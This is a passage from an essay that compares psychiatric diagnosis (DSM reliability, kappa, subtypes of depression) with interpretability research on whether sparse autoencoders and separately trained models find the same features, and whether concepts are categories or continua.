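The test of intervention is the hardest to carry out. Researchers have to randomly assign both members and non-members of a group to a drug or an alternative, and see whether the drug's advantage differs between members and non-members. Showing that the drug helps members is not enough, because it might help non-members as much.

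One proposed subtype of depression is defined by raised levels of C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation that an ordinary blood test can measure. About 27% of depressed patients have raised levels. Research cited in the DSM papers suggests that these patients do better on certain other antidepressants than on the usual first choice, a selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor. Levels of the protein vary continuously, so the subtype has no natural boundary. Infection, obesity and arthritis all raise them, so the patients need not share a cause. A patient's level can also change within weeks. The subtype would therefore fail the test of discreteness, and perhaps those of causal basis and stability. But if randomised trials confirm the difference in drug response, doctors would still have good reason to order the blood test before choosing a drug.

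## Do different methods and different models find the same concepts?

In the 1970s, two American psychiatrists who examined the same patient often gave different diagnoses. The third edition of the DSM, published in 1980, introduced symptom checklists largely to solve this problem. The first goal was reliability, which meant getting clinicians to apply a term like "major depression" to the same people, even before anyone knew what major depression was.

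Interpretability researchers can make a similar check by running a method twice on one model, or by comparing two models, to see whether they find the same features. Psychiatry's experience helps show how much they could conclude if the features matched.

### Agreement between clinicians

Two clinicians will sometimes agree by luck, so psychiatrists measure agreement with a statistic called kappa:

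kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Psychometric properties of the German version of the clinician-administered PTSD scale* reports test-retest results for 87 people assessed for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Of these, 55 met the criteria both times, 21 met them neither time, and 11 met them only once, so the two assessments agreed for 76 people, or 87.4%. But most of these people had the disorder, so two unrelated assessments with the same totals would still have agreed 57.6% of the time. Kappa is (0.874 − 0.576) ÷ (1 − 0.576) = 0.70.

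Before the DSM's fifth edition appeared in 2013, its developers ran field trials at eleven academic centres in the United States and Canada. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* describes how two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, as they would in ordinary practice. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.67 for PTSD but only 0.28 for major depression. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* lists the low figure for depression among the criticisms of the trials. If each clinician had diagnosed depression in 30% of patients, a kappa of 0.28 would mean that the second clinician confirmed only about half of the first one's diagnoses, compared with 77% at a kappa of 0.67.

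A low kappa does not show that depression is unreal. David Kupfer, who chaired the DSM-5 task force, told Psychiatric News (2012) that depression and anxiety can fluctuate over several weeks, so some patients may have changed between interviews. An editorial, *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, points out that clinicians had to decide after a single interview, with little information from anyone else. These are reasonable explanations for the low kappa, but a scientist who recruits patients based on one interview will still get a mixed group.

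A high kappa would show even less about whether a diagnosis picks out a real disorder. If the manual defined "Monday insomnia" as poor sleep in anyone born on a Monday, clinicians with birth certificates and a clear question about sleep would agree almost perfectly, because the rule is easy to apply. We wouldn't conclude that they had discovered a disorder. Reliability does limit validity, because a diagnosis that clinicians assign nearly at random cannot predict much, but when clinicians agree, we still have to find out why.

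### Training the same tool twice

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) a second time is the closest equivalent to asking a second clinician for a diagnosis. Each training run starts from random numbers, which the researcher sets with a "seed". If an SAE finds the units that a model really uses, runs with different seeds should find the same units.

Researchers usually judge whether two runs learned the same feature by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for directions at right angles. They commonly call two features the same if the similarity is above 0.7. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost never come near that, so chance matches are much less of a problem than they are for clinicians. The threshold is still fairly generous. In the earlier toy model, the directions for depression, (0.6, 0.8), and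 exhaustion, (0, 1), have a similarity of 0.8 and would count as the same feature.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same model and the same text, in the same order, and changed only the random seed. They then matched each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize total similarity. An SAE has one set of numbers for detecting each feature and another for rebuilding the activation from it, and a feature counted as shared only if both matched. Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. For the larger Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 features each shared 30%.

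The share of features found in only one SAE fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs on the small model, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still appeared in none of the other eight. An older SAE design that penalises the total strength of the features gave more stable results than the newer "TopK" design, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features for each input.

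Many of the unshared features still looked meaningful. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and an automatic test gave this description a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its nearest counterpart in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. So a researcher who finds an easily named feature in one SAE cannot be sure that a second run would find it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a list of the features the model uses. That would make its features something like Zachar's practical kinds.

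A larger study suggests this is too pessimistic about the important features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, an early language model, each with about 16,000 features. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many features reappeared almost every time, a smaller group almost never did, and few were in between.

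Deleting unstable features harmed the SAE's ability to rebuild the activations and GPT-2's ability to predict text far less than deleting stable ones did. This was true even though the researchers deleted four unstable features for every stable one, to account for unstable features being active less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial properties of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

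Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, although their individual directions differed, so they were not simply noise. Two survey grids laid at different angles can cover the same field in this way. If a model's representation of low mood occupied such a region, every SAE could detect it even though no two divided it into the same features. A researcher should then report the region and leave the individual features unnamed.

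Good performance by an SAE does not guarantee that its features will recur, according to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

### Larger dictionaries and smaller pieces

Researchers also have to choose how many features an SAE may learn, much as psychiatrists writing a diagnostic manual have to choose how finely to divide disorders. In a small SAE, one feature may respond to all text in base64, a code that turns data into letters and digits. In a larger one, separate features may respond to the letters, the digits, and base64 that encodes ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting.

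Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that large SAEs do more than split the features of small SAEs into finer ones, so a small SAE is not just a less detailed version of a large one. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete, and made of parts that cannot be broken down further. They tested the last two requirements.

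To test completeness, they took features from a larger SAE and added them one at a time to a smaller one trained on the same layer of GPT-2. A feature that improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction of activations had supplied missing information, while one that worsened it had duplicated something already there. Of 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close match in an SAE half the size. Adding such features, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure", generally improved the smaller SAE, so small SAEs leave some things out altogether.

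To test whether features can be broken down further, Leask and colleagues trained a second, much smaller SAE, called a "meta-SAE", to rebuild the directions that a large SAE had learned. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into pieces for scientists, Germany, famous people, space, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's pieces, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. But the pieces accounted for only 55% of the variation in the original directions, so it would be too strong to say that the "Einstein" feature is nothing more than the sum of these pieces.

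They attribute such compounds to the pressure on SAEs to use few features at a time. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features, one for each colour and shape, describes a blue square with two features, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have a feature for each combination, so it can describe the blue square with one. The larger dictionary uses fewer features at a time, but it captures nothing new and no longer shows that a blue square and a blue circle share a colour.

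### The theory of atomic features

By this point the evidence seemed to favour the view that SAE features are conveniences. In October 2026, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg replied in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that a model may have one true set of features, and that SAEs would still differ in roughly the ways researchers have observed.

They begin with a more exact form of the assumption that an activation is a sum of features:

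f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Here f(x) is the model's representation of a text x, each a is a direction, and each z is the strength of a feature in that text. There are M features, perhaps far more than the space has dimensions, but each text contains at most K of them. The directions must be distinct enough that no two mixtures of K or fewer features produce the same activation. The texts must also be "rich", meaning that every combination of K features occurs, with enough variety in their relative strengths.

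Now suppose someone proposes a rival dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly, with m features in total and at most k for any text. The uniqueness theorem places tight limits on the rival:

- If m = M and k = K, it is the same dictionary with the features listed in a different order.
- It cannot have k smaller than K.
- If m is smaller than M, then k must be at least 2K.

Removing even one feature from the true dictionary would force the rival dictionary to use twice as many features to describe some texts. Peng and colleagues compare this to a language in which nobody can drop a word without sometimes needing sentences twice as long. They also had the proofs checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step, so the doubt is about whether real models meet the conditions the proofs assume.

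By assumption, the first condition excludes the ambiguity in the earlier toy model, where one activation could stand for depression alone or for sadness and exhaustion together. The second excludes the nine-feature dictionary of coloured shapes. If "blue" and "square" vary separately in strength, the activations for blue squares fill a plane, and a single "blue square" direction covers only one line in it. But if the two always occur in the same proportion, a single direction is enough, and the theorem no longer applies. The theorem also allows rival dictionaries with more than M features and the same K. It supports the idea of true features only for models whose features vary freely, and researchers don't yet know how many do.

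A real SAE has too few features and rebuilds activations only approximately. The second main result, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, is about what such an SAE will find. Let pᵢ be the share of texts in which feature i is active, and rank the features from most to least common. For an SAE with m features, let T(m) be the sum of these shares for every feature ranked below m. If the SAE uses a suitable number of features per text and its error is close to the minimum, it will recover feature i whenever

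pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M.

Suppose every text contains exactly one of five features, which occur in 60%, 30%, 8.5%, 1% and 0.5% of texts, and C is 10. With m = 3, the two rarest features make up 1.5%, so the threshold is ten times that, 15%, and the SAE is sure to find the first two features. With m = 4, the threshold falls to 5%, and the SAE is sure to find the third as well. As the SAE grows, it recovers more of the features, starting with the most common. Two SAEs of different sizes, or trained on different texts, should therefore share the features that exceed the threshold for both and may differ in the rest.

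The guarantee is weak in practice. If the frequency of features falls with the square of their rank, an SAE of size m is guaranteed to recover only a number of features proportional to the square root of m. For an SAE of size 4,096, that is 64 times some constant. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than the guarantee requires.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers used for searching and sorting. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. In the SAEs with 4,096 features, 72.6% of the directions for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match in all five larger SAEs. When they compared features by the texts that activated them instead of by direction, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%.

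They then trained SAEs of equal size on five collections of text, including one made up only of datasets built from Wikipedia and another with none of those datasets. Pairs of SAEs shared 26% to 59% of their features. They compared this with principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which activations vary most. Its overlap was at most 15% and usually about 1%, so the similarity of the texts does not fully explain the overlap between SAEs.

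The theory also predicts that a broad feature that splits as an SAE grows should return in a still larger SAE, which has room for both the broad feature and its parts. In an SAE with 512 features, a feature for words beginning with "a" was active on 96% of the tested words beginning with "ab". In an SAE with 2,048 features, the corresponding feature was active on only 24%, because a separate "ab" feature was active on most of them instead. In the largest SAE, the broad feature was back up to 95%, and there was also an "ab" feature. However, the dip disappeared when the researchers let the smaller SAEs use more features per text, so splitting may come mainly from the limit that researchers set on that number.

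### What is still in dispute about features

The results for seeds, sizes and training texts look contradictory at first:

| Source | What changed between SAEs | Features per SAE | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Random seed | 131,072 | 30% shared |
| Paulo and Belrose | Random seed | 32,768 | 42% shared |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Random seed | 16,384 | Average feature in 75% of other runs |
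| Peng and colleagues | Size | 4,096, against five larger sizes | About 70% in all of them |
| Peng and colleagues | Training text | 16,384 | 26% to 59% shared |

The percentages are only roughly comparable because the models and matching rules differ, but most of the results could be true together. About 3,000 of the 4,096 features persist in the larger SAEs, which is little more than 2% of the 131,072 features in the largest one. That SAE could have a small stable core even if most of its features would change with the seed.

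The two sides disagree about what larger SAEs would achieve. Leask and colleagues doubt that simply training larger SAEs will produce a canonical set of units. Peng and colleagues expect larger SAEs to split compounds such as "Einstein" into stable parts, if researchers allow enough features per text. Experiments on vision models give some reason for caution. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) find that specific features regularly suppress the general ones above them. For example, a "tennis racket" feature might switch off "tennis". According to the atomic theory, this happens because the SAEs are too small or allow too few features at once. Researchers would need to vary SAE size, feature limit and random seed together on the same model to settle the matter.

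They would also need to look inside models that generate text, which Peng and colleagues name as the natural next step. An embedding is a model's final summary of a passage, and it may have a simpler structure than the activations halfway through a computation.

Confirming the predictions would not prove that atoms exist either. Common features might persist across SAEs only because any method that compresses text will find what is common in it. And even if a model has a unique set of features, they could be bad categories. For example, a model trained on a manual that included "Monday insomnia" might represent it as an atom.

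### Whether models converge

Finding the same representations in separately trained models would be better evidence, since a quirk in one model should not recur in another. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed that neural networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text, because all are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

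The coordinates in two models have no common meaning, so researchers compare how each model relates the same items to one another. They give a vision model 1,024 pictures and a language model the captions. One measure, mutual nearest neighbours, finds the ten pictures closest to each picture and counts how many of their captions are also among the ten closest to that picture's caption. Another, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities between items and gives a score from 0 to 1. In Huh's comparisons, scores were higher for more capable language models.

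*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some of this rise did not come from shared content. Models that use more numbers to represent each input get higher CKA scores even when their representations are unrelated. Models with more layers also tend to score higher, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. With more comparisons, the best score is likely to be higher by chance.

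Their correction resembles the one in kappa. They shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, repeat the whole comparison 200 times, and take a score that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed. If this threshold is τ and the maximum possible score is 1, then

corrected score = (observed score − τ) ÷ (1 − τ)

with anything below zero set to zero. An observed score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17.

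In 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues instead propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models come to agree on which things are close to each other but not on how far apart they are. For example, if one model puts three items at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from a picture of a dog, another might put them at 1, 4 and 9. The two models would agree on the picture's nearest neighbours but not on the overall geometry.

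In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues argued in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove a real trend. The CKA expected by chance differs from layer to layer, because it depends on how many dimensions a layer effectively uses. Suppose two models match best at a pair of layers where the score is 0.6 and chance would give 0.1, while chance would give 0.5 at some other pair. If researchers correct the best score over all layers, the threshold will be near 0.5 and the corrected score only 0.2, compared with 0.56 if they correct for chance at the matching pair alone.

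This seems to happen in real models. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction changed the correlation with size from 0.68 to −0.85, which made larger models look less alike. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed middle or final layers, the trend kept its original direction. They conclude that convergence of the overall geometry remains an open question. They also point out that the Platonic hypothesis implies agreement on all distances, but the evidence for it comes from nearest neighbours, which are a much weaker test.

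Another 2026 study found that agreement on nearest neighbours collapsed on very large sets of pictures. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to the change of scale. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,024 pictures, but the closest 0.001% of a million. Two models might both place a spaniel closer to a terrier than to a truck, and still differ on which of a thousand spaniels are most alike.

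### When untrained models agree more

All these corrections test whether models are more alike than they would be by chance, but models could also be alike for reasons other than chance or a shared understanding of the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems, and also compared untrained versions of the models with random weights. The average CKA was 0.612 for the trained models and 0.864 for the untrained ones. Nearest-neighbour overlap was also lower after training, at 0.435 compared with 0.592 before.

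An untrained model has learned nothing about language or the world. But nearly all current language models share a basic design, so inputs with many of the same words tend to produce similar activations in any of them, even before training. Comparing the results with shuffled data cannot correct for this similarity, because shuffling breaks the link between each input and its activation. Usama and Chang infer that models start out similar and diverge during training, and that the remaining similarity comes from their shared design and the shared statistics of text.

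That inference goes somewhat too far. Two models could start out similar for trivial reasons and become less similar overall, yet end up sharing features that matter more. The result still shows that a raw score of 0.6 between trained models is not evidence that they have learned the same concepts. It weakens comparisons between vision and language models less, because a picture and its caption have no words in common.

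Their other findings show that models can be similar without being correct. Models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), though the pattern reversed in mathematics. Similarity was also high in the layers before a model reached its answer (0.875) and low afterwards (0.274).

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, add a philosophical reason for caution. A state in a model might occur when the model is shown a dog and also when it is shown a horse in bad light. The state could represent dogs, with occasional mistakes, or it could represent dogs-or-badly-lit-horses. Jerry Fodor called the difficulty of deciding between these the disjunction problem. Finding a matching state in a second model doesn't help, because the second model may respond to badly lit horses too. Landau and Keren think that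 deciding requires looking at how the rest of the system uses the state.

### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has tried since about 2021 to explain why we should expect different models to learn the same concepts. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that the physical world lends itself to certain summaries, and that a wide range of minds, human or artificial, will learn roughly the same ones.

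Ten thermometers in a room give slightly different readings because each has its own small error, but the readings rise and fall together as the room warms and cools. The room's temperature is a good summary of the readings because, once we know it, one thermometer's reading doesn't help us predict another's. We can also still work out the temperature if we lose any one of the thermometers.

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell turn these into mathematical conditions. Let X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ be the parts of some system and Λ (lambda) a hidden variable that summarises them. The first condition is that the parts are independent given Λ:

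P(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ)

This is the local independence that latent class analysis assumes for symptoms. The second condition is redundancy, which means that several different parts of the system each contain enough information to determine Λ. A variable that meets both conditions is called a "natural latent".

The simplest case shows why two observers would converge. Suppose one observer's summary, Λ, makes two parts of a system, X₁ and X₂, independent, and another observer's summary, Λ′, can be read off from either part alone. Given Λ, the reading of Λ′ from X₁ must be independent of the reading from X₂. But both readings are Λ′, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant. Λ′ is therefore constant once Λ is known, so anyone who knows Λ also knows Λ′. If each summary meets both conditions, each observer can work out the other's,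 and they have the same concept under different names. Wentworth and Lorell have also proved approximate versions, which matter because no real system meets the conditions exactly.

The comparison with psychiatry shows why the second condition, redundancy, is needed. A researcher could easily satisfy independence alone by giving every possible combination of symptoms its own class, because the symptoms would then be trivially independent within each class. Redundancy rules this out, because nobody could tell which class a patient was in without knowing every symptom.

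Neurosyphilis comes fairly close to a natural latent, since one infection accounts for many signs and a doctor can recognise it from various subsets of them. Depression might have no natural latent, because if lost sleep causes fatigue, as the network account holds, the two will remain linked even among people who are equally depressed. A natural latent can also be a dimension rather than a category, as with the temperature of a room.

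Critics object that abstractions depend on the observer. The independence condition applies only after someone has divided the world into parts and decided which parts to measure. A botanist groups tomatoes with potatoes because of their shared ancestry, and a cook groups tomatoes with onions because both go into the same sauces.

Wentworth replies that the world determines which abstractions are available to learn, and an observer's interests affect which of those are worth learning. A cook who needed to know which plants catch the same diseases would need the botanist's grouping. Redundancy strengthens the reply because observers can learn the same thing from different evidence. Someone who reads only the thermometers on the north wall and someone who reads only those on the south wall will arrive at the same temperature.

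I find this convincing for temperature and much less so for mental disorders. The proof assumes that both observers make the same predictions about the same parts. A clinician sees how a patient moves, speaks and sleeps over several months, while a language model has only what people wrote. The two could form different summaries, each natural for the observations it summarizes. The hypothesis also has little bearing on cases where no natural latent exists. In those cases, observers may well divide things up according to their training.

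### Shared training data

Developers train language models mostly on text from the same public web, and much of the material there about depression derives from one manual. Two models may therefore agree about depression because they learned from the same source, as two psychiatrists might agree because they studied the same checklist.

Agreement between two models can be much weaker evidence that a feature is real if they were trained on the same text. Suppose each model has a 10% chance of forming some spurious feature. If their errors are independent, both will form it only 1% of the time, so finding a feature in both would be good evidence that it is real. If the error comes from text that both were trained on, both will form it almost 10% of the time, and finding a feature in the second model as well adds almost no evidence that it is real.

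Usama and Chang cite a 2025 study which found that overlap in models' datasets and tasks is one cause of their similarity. Such overlap could also explain why SAEs find similar features. When Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on different texts, they did not retrain the underlying model, so its training data stayed the same. They also compared their two embedding models directly. About 11,000 of the roughly 131,000 features in each had a close match in the other, including features for mechanical bearings and for species of milkvetch. People have written about both subjects in fairly consistent terms, so the two models could have learned these distinctions from shared conventions in that writing rather than from the structure of the world.

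Agreement between models is more informative when they were trained on different kinds of data. Some of the vision models in Gröger's comparison were trained with captions or labels that people wrote, while others were trained on images alone. If the image-only models agree with a language model about which things are similar, shared text cannot be the reason, though people's choices about what to photograph might still contribute.

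For depression, the closest equivalent would be a model trained on data such as sleep, movement and later relapse, but not on diagnoses or patients' descriptions of themselves. If it grouped people the same way a language model groups their writing, the DSM would be a much less likely explanation for the agreement. Researchers would also have to leave out prescriptions, because doctors choose drugs partly by diagnosis, so a model could recover the DSM's categories from them.

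## Can we test whether a model's concept is a category or a continuum?

Agreement between two models about which texts sound depressed doesn't show whether they treat depression as something a writer either has or lacks, or as a matter of degree. The list of features that an SAE finds is also poor evidence, because an SAE can divide a continuum into separate features, much as a latent class model can divide severity into mild, moderate and severe classes.

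### How an SAE can create categories

Suppose a network draws animals. Its early layers identify the requested animal and represent it as fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and neck length. The later layers draw from those numbers alone. A researcher who trains an SAE on the later layers may still find a "giraffe" feature and an "elephant" feature. All giraffes have similar values for the fifty numbers, so the SAE can use fewer features by representing the whole combination with one direction. With a larger dictionary, the researcher may also find a "fat giraffe" feature.

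The "giraffe" feature would reliably indicate that the network was drawing a giraffe, but it would be the wrong description of how the network draws. The researcher could show this by setting the fifty numbers to a combination that no animal in the training data had, such as a mouse's size with a giraffe's neck. If the network draws a convincing long-necked mouse, it must be using the attributes, since no species feature covers that case.

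The problem may be less severe in a language model, which does thousands of different things. An SAE's dictionary has limited room for each, so fifty attributes that can describe any animal may take up less space than a thousand species. But a researcher can't tell from the features alone which of these has happened.

Psychologists who sort people with clustering methods face a similar difficulty. Toffalini (2022) reviewed 191 studies that clustered human participants, and none concluded that there was only one cluster.

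An SAE's design also affects which concepts it can find. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out how concepts must be arranged in activation space for each common design to give them their own features. In the ReLU and JumpReLU designs, a feature is active on one side of a flat boundary and inactive on the other, so a concept gets its own feature only if such a boundary can separate it from everything else. The TopK design, which keeps only the k strongest features, suits concepts that lie at different angles and all need the same number of dimensions.

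These assumptions matter for anything that comes in degrees. Suppose neutral texts lie at 0 along some direction, mildly depressed texts at 1 and severely depressed texts at 3. A ReLU feature can pick out the severe texts with a boundary at 2, or all the depressed texts with a boundary at 0.5. It cannot pick out only the mild ones, because a feature that is active at 1 must also be active at either 0 or 3. Even if the model represented mild depression as a separate condition, no single feature of this SAE could show it.

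Hindupur and colleagues found such failures on artificial data. They scored features by F1, which is 1 if a feature is active on every member of a cluster and on nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU features scored 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could isolate, but no more than 0.5 on one that it couldn't. In another test, with five clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variation only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions.

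Hindupur and colleagues also built a design called SpaDE, which activates features according to how close an activation is to learned landmarks. It scored 1 on both clusters in the first test. However, the concepts in all these tests were mutually exclusive groups, so the tests measure only how well each design finds categories that exist. On a smooth range of severity, SpaDE would presumably place several landmarks along the range and return a feature for each. They acknowledge that SpaDE can produce overly specialised features, and in the first test it split one of the clusters in two.

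### Continuous concepts in pieces

Many concepts seem to vary smoothly inside language models. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differed mainly in one respect, such as a temperature, an age, a colour or a day of the week. The activations formed smooth curves and surfaces, called manifolds, with similar meanings close together. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the "Wednesday" position to the "Thursday" position, the probabilities of the model's answers also changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the shape.

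An SAE can represent a manifold in three ways:

- **Capture:** a small set of shared features serves as coordinates for the whole shape.
- **Shattering:** each feature covers its own small region, with almost no overlap.
- **Dilution:** many features cover overlapping regions, and no small set accounts for the whole.

The result depends partly on how many features the researcher lets the SAE use at a time. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. The SAEs captured the shapes best when they could use about four features at a time. With fewer, they broke the shapes into pieces, and with more, they spread them too thinly across features. The same continuum can therefore appear as a set of coordinates or as something like a set of categories.

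On Llama's real activations, SAEs of five designs generally produced dilution. When the concept was calendar years, some features were active for every year with the same last digit, and others carried information about the decade. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, gives an example from temperature. A feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" was active at one end of the scale, and one labelled "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments" was active at the other. Someone who read only the labels might think the model had two separate weather concepts.

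Dilution could also explain some of the disagreement between SAEs trained with different random seeds, since there are many equally good ways to cut up a curve.

To reassemble the pieces, Bhalla and colleagues grouped features by whether they were active together more or less often than their individual frequencies would predict. This recovered the scales for temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. They consider it a workaround, because features that respond to several unrelated things make the grouping less reliable. The idea still suggests a simple check for depression. If an SAE has separate features for sadness, hopelessness and despair, a researcher can see whether they replace one another in order as texts describe more severe depression.

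### Features that need more than one dimension

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, developed a formal test of whether a feature that occupies several dimensions is one thing or several simpler features combined. They call a feature f reducible if someone can rotate and shift its coordinates so that they divide into two parts, a and b, in either of these ways:

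- The feature is separable, meaning that the parts are statistically independent: p(a, b) = p(a) × p(b). Latitude and longitude might be an example.
- The feature is a mixture, meaning that the parts are never active together. Breeds of dog might be an example, since a word for a poodle would activate one part and a word for a beagle another.

Real activations seldom meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. The separability index is

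S(f) = the minimum of I(a; b) over all rotations

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing a reveals about b. It is zero if they are independent, so a low S means that the feature separates into independent parts. The mixture index is

M(f) = the maximum, over all directions v and offsets c, of P(|v·f + c| < ε × the root mean square of v·f + c)

Geometrically, this means placing a thin straight band across the cloud of activations at every angle and position, and recording the largest share of the activations that it contains. Engels and colleagues set ε, which controls the band's width, to 0.1. In a mixture, one part is zero for many of the activations, so a single band can contain all of those.

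A circle is irreducible by both measures. Its two coordinates depend on each other however it is rotated, because a point at the far right must be halfway up. If the points are spread evenly around the circle, the fullest band holds only about 22% of them.

Engels and colleagues grouped the features of a GPT-2 SAE into 1,000 clusters and ranked them by the two indices combined. The days of the week, which form a circle in calendar order, came 9th. The years of the twentieth century came 15th and the months 28th.

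They then tested whether models use such circles, with prompts like "Two days from Monday is". In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they moved the activation for one day to another day's place on the circle. In early layers, this affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activation. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 of 49 such prompts correctly, so finding a shape in a model does not show that the model can use it for the task.

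An irreducible representation can still consist of separate categories. Seven tight clumps at the corners of a heptagon would be irreducible, and the names of the days produced roughly that pattern. Those names alone cannot distinguish clumps from a continuous ring, because none of them refers to a time between Monday and Tuesday. Engels and colleagues therefore gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The early phrase moved towards Sunday and the late one towards Tuesday. This was a small check, with fourteen phrases at one layer and a plot instead of a statistical test, but it suggests that the gaps appeared because the day names don't cover the times in between.

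### Sudden changes between neighbouring inputs

Another approach is to look for a jump at the category boundary. In categorical perception, people find it easier to tell apart two stimuli from different categories than two from the same category, even when the physical difference is the same. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, looked for this effect in how six language models represent numbers.

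For each pair of numbers from 4 to 20, one formula predicted the distance between their activations from the difference in their logarithms. A second formula added a fixed amount if the two numbers were on opposite sides of 10. The second formula fitted better in all six models, at every layer in the main analysis. The effect was much larger at 100, absent at 15 and very small at 150.

Written numbers go from one digit to two between 9 and 10. This convention was apparently enough to produce a category in the models, even though quantity does not change abruptly there. Only two of the models could place the boundary at or near 10 when asked.

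Cacioli found no jump between cold and hot temperatures at about 22°C, and concludes that having words for two categories isn't enough to create a jump. This result is less convincing because the temperatures ran from −20 to 100°C, and so included minus signs and changes in the number of digits, which could have hidden a jump at 22°C. People also differ about where "hot" begins.

Training on labels can also create boundaries. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) implies that learning to classify inputs expands a network's representation space near the boundaries between classes and contracts it elsewhere. A model trained to label patients as depressed or not could therefore develop a sharp division at five symptoms, even if severity varied smoothly among patients.

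*Features Emerge as Discrete States* (Miao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports discrete features in Dora-VAE, a model that compresses and reconstructs 3D shapes. Most of the features in the paper's SAE were active in stripes along one axis, as if each recorded only whether a point on the shape was in a certain region. Since points can lie anywhere in space, one might have expected the model to store each point's position as three graded quantities.

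They then ran 848,000 experiments on 53,000 objects, each time removing one feature in steps of 5%. The error in the reconstructed shape typically grew slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The change was most abrupt for the features that mattered most. In one example, parts of the shape disappeared and reappeared elsewhere instead of sliding across.

The stripes are weak evidence, because an SAE with 512 features that uses about eight of them per point could easily divide a smooth axis into stripes. The removal experiments are better evidence, since they depend on how Dora-VAE reconstructs the shape. But if positions lie along a curve, subtracting one SAE feature can push an activation off the curve, as Bhalla and colleagues warn, to where no real point lies. A sudden failure there reveals little about how the model handles ordinary points. A fairer test would be to move an activation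 gradually from one real point's position to its neighbour's and see whether the reconstruction changes smoothly or abruptly.

*The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models* (2026) applies a test of this general kind to words. The researchers fill a gap in a prompt with a blend of two words' vectors, such as 70% of one and 30% of the other, and measure the relative probabilities of two answers, one for each word. Their 1,000 items cover colour, temperature, size, speed, hardness, weight and brightness, and they run the same items on untrained models. An abrupt switch from one answer to the other as the proportions change would suggest that the model treats the blend as one word or the other.

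But probabilities can exaggerate such a switch. A language model gives each possible answer a score and converts the scores to probabilities with a function that, for two answers, is S-shaped. If the first answer's score minus the second's rises steadily from −6 to 6 as the blend changes, the first answer's probability climbs from about 5% to about 95% between the one-quarter and three-quarter points, although nothing inside the model has jumped. Researchers should therefore check the scores as well.

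### Running a taxometric study on activations

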